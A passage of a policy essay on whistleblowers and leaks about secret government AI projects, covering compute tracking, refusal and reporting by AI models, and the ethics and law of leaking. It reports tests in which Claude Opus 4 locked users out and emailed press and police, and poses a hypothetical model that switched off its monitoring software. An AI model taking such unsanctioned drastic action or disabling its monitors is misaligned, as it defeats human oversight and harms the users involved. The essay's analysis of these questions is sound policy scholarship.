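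The House Democrats also warned that an AI tool could combine information that agencies are supposed to keep apart. A database that holds messages from many compartments would help catch a leaker, but it would also let a future Snowden copy everything from one place. AI search tools may also let some employees find and understand material that used to be scattered across many systems. This is probably the main way AI could improve an insider's chances, and agencies can limit it by restricting what the tools can access.

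Employees and contractors will probably notice many risks from advanced AI before outsiders do, according to *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026). The paper proposes a mathematical method that aims to protect insiders who report these risks. If an auditor inspects a company only after receiving a report, the company can infer that somebody talked. The paper therefore proposes making inspections partly random, so that a report makes an inspection more likely but never certain.

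For example, suppose an auditor has a 5% chance of inspecting a laboratory in an ordinary month and a 10% chance after a report. If managers thought there was a 10% chance that someone had reported them that month, an inspection would raise their estimate only to about 18%. But nine reports in ten would not lead to an inspection that month. Random inspections also cannot hide a source who reports something that only three people knew, or whose employer has already read their messages about it.

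### What a large project cannot easily hide

A large AI project needs specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, even if few people work on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies supply the chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. A government could build a secret model with a tiny research team and still depend on thousands of people at other companies.

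These suppliers know much less than researchers do. A chip company's sales staff would know that someone had placed a large order, but not what the model was for. Even locating chips is difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

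Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also attract less attention and employ fewer people, so there are fewer insiders to expose the sites that satellites are more likely to miss.

Research on new methods can be smaller still. About half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, according to work that Scher cites. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project eventually needs far more computing power to compete at the frontier.

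This physical evidence is most useful against secret development. Sabotage code may need little computing power. A surveillance model can run in a publicly known commercial data centre, and a satellite image of the building would not show whose messages the model was processing.

Researchers who study how countries could check each other's AI projects therefore want insiders to report what other methods miss. Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on certain AI research, in rough order of priority, and puts whistleblowers first among the ways of finding secret projects. He suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and cash rewards. He points to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker recommend similar rewards. However, exposing a secret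 government program might not lead to a fine, in which case the reward would need other funding.

Scher also suggests that leaders order their staff to report violations. CIA director James Schlesinger did this in 1973, when he told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Their answers filled a file nicknamed the "family jewels", which covered some of the domestic spying that Seymour Hersh exposed the following year.

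Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, because a government determined to hide something could block a hotline. Employees could also see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared to the inspectors. An engineer would then know if the declaration left out a training run they had worked on. This would help when a program is compartmented, because someone who knows only one part can still check whether the declaration includes it.

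A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), expects people in secret projects to come forward because they may fear the technology themselves. Some would, judging by the number of AI researchers who have warned about their own employers. But a secret project would probably choose staff who were less worried about AI than about a rival country getting it first. Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear how well whistleblower programs would work, since that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

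All these plans also assume that governments have agreed to let insiders talk to inspectors. Without such an agreement and a change in American law, a US official who told a foreign inspector about a classified AI project would risk prosecution under the Espionage Act.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) found it unclear how far existing law would protect whistleblowers in a government-led effort to build AGI, even if their reports stayed within the United States. It discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That would help a researcher who fears losing control of a system but can't show that the danger is "specific", as current law requires. This protection would matter more as teams shrink, because there might be no colleague with stronger evidence.

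### Whether AI systems would refuse or report

If AI replaces the people who might object, it matters whether the AI systems would object. They could refuse to do the work, or they could report it to someone outside the program.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. It compares a model to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such plans have always required, an argument very close to the one in *AI-Enabled Coups*. But for now, Anthropic also tells Claude to rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because the model's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's published rules in 2025 similarly told its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and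 gave whistleblowing as an example.

In tests, models have sometimes reported wrongdoing anyway. In May 2025 Anthropic described testing its Claude Opus 4 model in invented scenarios where its users were committing serious crimes. When testers gave the model access to a computer's command line and told it to take initiative, it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out or emailing the press and the police. Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model that behaves this way in tests may not do so in real use.

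Pistillo and colleagues consider this behaviour a security risk. They argue that if a model on a classified network sent secret information to an outsider, the result could be the same as a leak by a human employee. They want agencies to test models for such behaviour before using them, monitor them continuously, and block any attempt. Their case is strong for reports to the press. A model can misread a training exercise as a crime, and like a human analyst, it may see only part of a program. But an agency that applied this advice too broadly could train its models never to tell an inspector general about a real crime.

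Baker and colleagues briefly consider the opposite policy. An international agreement could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could have this training removed, but whoever removed it could talk. The safeguard is clever but weak, because removing the training might take only a few trusted people.

Among 3,000 employees given a bad order, a few are likely to object even if most obey. Using 3,000 copies of one AI model does not provide this protection, because the copies will tend to respond alike. If a developer can train one copy to cooperate, the rest will probably cooperate too. Grimes's formula would therefore be badly misleading if N were the number of copies of a model.

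Whether an AI system refuses a task depends on which model an agency uses. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it. Agencies may also develop their own AI under rules the public might never see. Even a model that refuses to help with an obvious crime may do each part of it that looks harmless. For example, a model asked to transcribe calls, match names and rank a list may have no way to detect that the list is for illegal surveillance.

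An agency could give its models a safe way to report to its inspector general, through a channel that stays on the classified network. The inspector general's staff would have to check the reports, and if millions of people used the system, even a small rate of false alarms could overwhelm them. They could start with cases in which a model refused a task and someone then changed its instructions to make it comply. The logs that Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to monitor would record these cases, and an employee who saw the logs could also take them to the inspector general.

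## When leaking a secret program can be justified

Edward Snowden and Daniel Hale both broke the law to tell the public about programs that officials had approved. A court's verdict on a leaker doesn't settle whether the leak was justified. Most scholars who have tried to answer that question were thinking about war and surveillance, so a hypothetical case helps show how their answers would apply to AI.

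Suppose a US agency is secretly training a model that can do AI research. The president has approved the project, the Gang of Eight knows about it, and it breaks no law. In 3 of 40 safety tests, the model switched off its monitoring software. The project's leaders decide to train a larger version anyway because they think a rival state is close behind. A researcher complains to a manager and then to the inspector general, who calls the complaint a policy disagreement. The researcher then gives a newspaper a four-page summary of the test results that leaves out the training method.

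### Why the other checks may not be enough

The political scientist Rahul Sagar argues in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that the US Constitution lets presidents keep secrets but gives nobody else a reliable way to tell whether they are abusing that power. Judges and members of Congress tend to defer to the president on national security, and officials rarely expose their own side. Sagar therefore defends some leaks, though he calls this conclusion "bitter medicine". Nobody elected the leakers or the reporters who help them, and the public can't be sure which disclosures to believe.

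Aftergood (2014), reviewing Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks*, thinks Sagar gives up on the other checks on secrecy too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, a government appeals panel fully overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%. That record is impressive, but people can ask the panel to release a document only if they know it exists.

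The warrantless wiretapping program that began after the September 2001 attacks is better evidence for Sagar's side. Benkler (2014), in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, describes how the White House let only one lawyer in the responsible Justice Department office, John Yoo, learn enough to judge whether the program was legal. Yoo approved it, and his successors began to disown his opinion as soon as he left. Until early 2006, the chief judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about the program. The government replaced it in 2007, after *The New York Times* exposed it. An AI project could escape scrutiny in the same way if its leaders let only one outside expert see the safety tests.

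Benkler compares this kind of leak to an electric fuse blowing, because it happens when someone with knowledge but no authority can't tolerate any more. Officials can't predict who that will be, so they have to assume that a bad enough secret may come out. Leaks would be a less dependable check on a small team chosen for its loyalty.

### What the leak has to reveal

Sagar would allow a leak, according to Aftergood, only if:

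- it reveals an abuse of public authority
- the evidence is clear and convincing
- the threat to public safety is not disproportionate
- the leaker discloses as little as possible
- the leaker acts openly, unless the wrongdoing is gross.

Aftergood thought Snowden had met most, and perhaps all, of these conditions. The AI researcher has good evidence and has disclosed little, but a lawful project with the president's approval probably isn't an abuse of authority. Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, says a leak deserves praise if it reveals "serious moral or legal wrongdoing", and criticism or even punishment if it doesn't. The researcher could argue that training a larger model after those tests might be reckless enough to count as moral wrongdoing. The project's leaders would answer that it was their job to weigh that danger against the danger of falling behind a rival, and that they had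 done so. The leak probably fails Sagar's standard unless the leaders had hidden the test results from Congress.

In *Live and Let Leak*, Shafer (2014) called Sagar's recommendations too impractical and too restrictive. They do look too restrictive for secret AI programs, because a leak about a modest abuse of power could qualify as justified more easily than a leak about a lawful project that might kill a great many people.

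In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2015) calls leaking classified information "political vigilantism" because leakers cross the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state uses its power. In a democracy this is normally wrong, because citizens have decided collectively who holds that power. But she thinks other considerations can outweigh the wrong, only if the state is hiding either serious wrongdoing or a program that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should generally have tried lawful routes first, unless they were useless, and must take care to limit the harm.

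The researcher meets these conditions fairly easily. A government effort to build something its own engineers may not be able to control is surely a matter for public debate, whether or not it is legal.

But the public arguably ought to debate almost every large secret program, including some that exposure would ruin. Delmas replies that past leakers have responded to gaps in public knowledge that hardly anyone disputes. This reply is less reassuring for AI, because experts disagree widely about the danger. An employee who believes that all advanced AI development should stop could think the public must know about any secret training run, even one that had passed every test.

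### Whether the leaker should come forward

In *Just and Unjust Leaks*, Walzer describes whistleblowing as moral risk-taking that only fellow citizens can judge, and only afterwards. He thinks a leak was probably right if most people paying attention conclude that they should have heard about the operation and would have rejected it. He accepts leaks that expose clearly illegal or monstrously immoral conduct, but expects many others to fail this test, either because the secrecy was legitimate or because the leak endangered people in the field.

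Walzer's test is hard to apply to a dangerous AI project. If the leak stops the project, nobody will learn whether the larger model would have escaped control. If the work continues and nothing goes wrong, the researcher will look like an alarmist, even if the risk was real. The test also gives the researcher little guidance when deciding whether to leak.

His advice on how whistleblowers should act is more useful. He says whistleblowing counts as civil disobedience only if the whistleblower first tries to persuade a superior, then acts openly and chooses recipients with care. He approves of Snowden's choice of *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, but not of the *South China Morning Post*, which had no evident commitment to American democracy. He also thinks whistleblowers should accept some punishment, and that the worse the program they exposed, the lighter the punishment should be.

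Delmas disagrees that leakers should come forward and accept punishment. She argues that someone who discloses a secret to the public already addresses the community, and that the penalties are severe enough to justify anonymity.

A named source would be valuable in a technical case like this one, because reporters and members of Congress would want someone who could explain what the tests measured. But in an American court, the researcher would be accepting punishment from a jury that never heard the reason for the leak. Walzer's requirement would be much fairer if jurors could hear it.

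### Leaks that suit senior officials

Many leaks come from top officials or have their quiet consent. By the standard count, prosecutors brought roughly a dozen cases over leaks to the press in the 96 years after the Espionage Act, eight of them under President Obama (Pozen 2013). In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen argues that officials tolerate leaks partly because they benefit from them. They can plant a story anonymously, or let a subordinate talk to a reporter without giving full permission, which Pozen calls a "pleak". If prosecutors pursued every genuine leak, readers would realise that any unpunished story had official backing and would trust it less.

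Sagar doubts that leniency conceals much, since experienced observers can usually guess who gains from a story. He thinks governments prosecute so few leakers mainly because they face legal and technical obstacles and a press and public suspicious of secrecy. This explanation is compatible with Pozen's, and Pozen accepts that such obstacles matter.

Pozen's theory explains why leaks go unpunished and does not try to justify any particular leak, but it weakens the objection that a leaker breaks a rule everyone else follows. Senior officials could probably tell a reporter about a secret AI project's successes without penalty, while a researcher who described its failed tests could go to prison. General Cartwright's pardon suggests how much rank can help. With such uneven enforcement, the public would learn about the project mostly from people who wanted it to continue.

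### One person's judgement against the government's

A leaker may badly misjudge the harm. Walzer points out that officials have analysts and advisers to help them think through consequences, while a whistleblower is usually alone. The AI researcher might understand the failed tests better than anyone in the White House but know nothing about the rival's project. If the rival were six months behind and ran no safety tests, delaying the American project could make a disaster more likely.

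Outsiders can't easily check the leaker's judgement later, either. Sagar notes that the damage from a leak is usually better kept secret too.

The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of people who know the secret. Suppose 100 people know about the project, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that a leak would do more good than harm and acting on that decision. If they judge independently, the chance of at least one harmful leak is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With ten people it is about 18%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse". The actual figures would be much lower because few people will risk prison, but the problem is real. One remedy is to consult others who know the facts and hold back if most of them disagree. In a compartmented project that monitors its staff, the researcher could hardly do that without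 attracting the security office's attention.

Governments make mistakes, and secrecy makes them harder to correct. Benkler cites the groupthink that a Senate committee found at the CIA before the invasion of Iraq. Officials can also stamp a program "top secret" without weighing the public's interest in knowing about it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* points out that the classification rules give no weight to informed public debate, even if the benefits of disclosure would plainly exceed the harm.

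Another objection is that voters elected the president and Congress, not the researcher, to make these decisions. The strength of this objection depends on what the elected officials knew. If the Gang of Eight saw the test results, questioned the engineers and still supported the project, the researcher would need an exceptionally good reason to overrule them. If they got a short oral briefing that left out the tests, they never really decided whether to accept the danger. Benkler calls this "oversight theater". Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, adds that overseers who must work in secret only become another group that the public can't observe.

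Even then, the researcher should normally try to get the missing results to Congress before going to a newspaper. A member of Congress can make a secret public with far less legal risk. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court held the next year that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so. A member who did the same with the AI tests might lose a committee seat but would not go to prison.

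### Open and closed societies

Secret programs are easier to expose in the United States than in China, where the press is not free and leakers face greater danger. One argument is that leaks therefore put open societies at a disadvantage. If the two countries are competing to build the most powerful AI, leaks could reveal a good deal about American work to China and very little about Chinese work to Americans. Sagar suggests that Snowden's disclosures may have helped China protect its plans for the South China Sea. A leaked AI training method could be even more useful to a rival, because the rival's engineers could use it immediately.

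Secrets are more likely to leak to the press in a democracy than in China, but Chinese government secrets leak too, as the China Cables showed. Rivals can also get secrets without the press. A ban on talking to reporters would not have stopped Linwei Ding from taking Google's AI trade secrets.

The contents of the leak matter more than the nationality of the leaker. A rival could not learn how to build the model from the researcher's four pages. It might hurry, though, once it learned that the American project existed and was going ahead despite the tests. Its engineers might also learn of a fault that their own model could share, which would make everyone safer. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

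Openness also has advantages in a competition. Congress ended the NSA's ineffective phone-records program only after Snowden exposed it. A closed government might keep paying for a useless or dangerous AI program for years because nobody could safely say it was failing.

Delmas instead argues that citizens of a democracy have a strong duty to respect the state's secrets because they had a say in who controls them, while citizens of an authoritarian state have little or no such duty. A Chinese researcher with the same test results would therefore need much less justification for leaking them, although the personal danger would be far greater.

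### How European law treats these leaks

Constantin Bucur worked in the section of Romania's domestic intelligence service that recorded phone calls. In 1996 he noticed that the service was tapping journalists, politicians and business people, often without recording a proper reason. His superiors told him to drop the matter. A member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service advised him to hold a press conference, because the committee's chairman was close to the service's director. Bucur released some of the tapes, and a military court gave him a suspended two-year sentence.

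In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had violated Constantin Bucur's freedom of expression by convicting him for disclosing illegal surveillance by its intelligence service. The court considered whether he had another effective way to report the problem, how much the information mattered to the public, whether it was genuine, what harm the disclosure did, whether he acted in good faith, and how severe the punishment was. It held that the public interest in learning about illegal surveillance outweighed the interest in maintaining confidence in the service.

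Unlike Bucur, the AI researcher has not exposed apparent lawbreaking, so the later judgment in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) is more helpful. The court ruled for an employee of the accounting firm PwC who had given a journalist the tax returns of multinational companies. It accepted that whistleblowers may deserve protection for revealing conduct that is legal but objectionable, or information that starts a serious public debate. That sounds much like Delmas's standard. Halet's documents were not state secrets, however, so a government scientist in Europe could cite the case but not rely on it.

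British judges had earlier taken a stricter view. David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for someone in his position to disclose information about intelligence without permission, even if it does no harm. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he could not argue in his defence that he had acted in the public interest. The judges thought the ban was compatible with free expression because he could have complained to senior officials, the police or ministers, or asked for permission to publish and gone to court if the government refused. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

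This reasoning depends on how well the official routes work. In Bucur's case, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether those routes were likely to be effective. The 2025 complaint against Tulsi Gabbard shows how long officials can delay a complaint, even when the employee follows the rules.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, at first opposed a public-interest defence but recommended one in *Protection of Official Data* (2020). Defendants would have to prove that the public interest favoured both the disclosure and the way they had made it. The AI researcher could use this defence without showing that anyone had broken the law, but would have to convince a jury that a newspaper was the right recipient. The commission also recommended an independent commissioner to investigate complaints about serious wrongdoing. Parliament replaced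 Britain's older spying laws with the National Security Act 2023, but left the 1989 act in place and adopted neither proposal.

### A public-interest defence for the United States

Benkler has proposed the most detailed defence for American leakers. Defendants would have to show that they reasonably believed they were exposing substantial lawbreaking or "systemic error, incompetence, or malfeasance", even if it was legal. They would also have to show that they tried to limit the harm and chose a channel likely to inform the public. The government could defeat the defence only with clear and convincing evidence of a specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighed the benefit of the leak. Embarrassment would not count as harm, nor would anger abroad at the crimes the leak revealed.

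The defence would not cover everyone with a political reason for leaking. Samuel Morison, who wanted a larger military budget, would not qualify because the photographs he leaked of a Soviet ship revealed no failure by the US government. Benkler tested the proposal on 22 cases since the Second World War and found that it mostly matched how they had ended.

The AI researcher could call the decision to ignore the tests a systemic error. But the project does not clearly fall under the subjects that Benkler would presume to be in the public interest, such as surveillance and serious human rights violations, and he expects judges to be reluctant to accept leaks on other subjects. Under his proposal, a law later passed in response to the leak would prove that the disclosure was reasonable, and even an unsuccessful bill would shift the burden of proof to the government. The rule on unsuccessful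 bills seems too generous, because almost any member of Congress can introduce one.

Opponents worry that such a defence would encourage reckless people to take risks with secrets. Benkler replies that a leaker would still risk prison if the defence failed, so most would remain cautious. A harder problem is that prosecutors might need to reveal more secrets to prove the harm. In the AI case, they might have to show a court what American spies knew about the rival's project. Benkler thinks judges should normally dismiss the charges if the government refuses to release relevant evidence, but this could free someone who had done serious damage. The Law Commission's approach reduces that risk by placing the burden of proof on the defendant, but a defendant with a good case may then have trouble getting the classified evidence to support it.

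Boot, in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, argues that a legal defence for leaking classified information cannot rest on the leaker's individual rights. He prefers a justification defence, under which breaking the law can be right in the circumstances. This defence fits leaks about secret AI programs well, because the public's need to know about a program's dangers matters more than the researcher's freedom to speak.

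Congress has shown little interest in a public-interest defence. Gabbard herself proposed one in 2020, when she was a Democratic member of the House, according to The Dissenter's *Proposed Reform To US Espionage Act Would Create Public Interest Defense*. Her bill did not advance, and the House Rules Committee blocked a similar amendment by Representative Rashida Tlaib in 2021, according to The Dissenter's *US Congresswoman Tlaib Reintroduces Amendment To Reform Espionage Act*.

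Tlaib and six other Democrats tried again on 12 March 2026 with the *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026*, which would require prosecutors to prove more about a defendant's state of mind. In June she offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would let defendants testify about their purpose. Its public-interest defence would cover lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The researcher could reasonably invoke that last provision, because the tests recorded a particular failure.

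The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, and wtfvote.us (2026), a legislation tracker, lists no vote on it. Congress is very unlikely to pass it before it lapses in January 2027.
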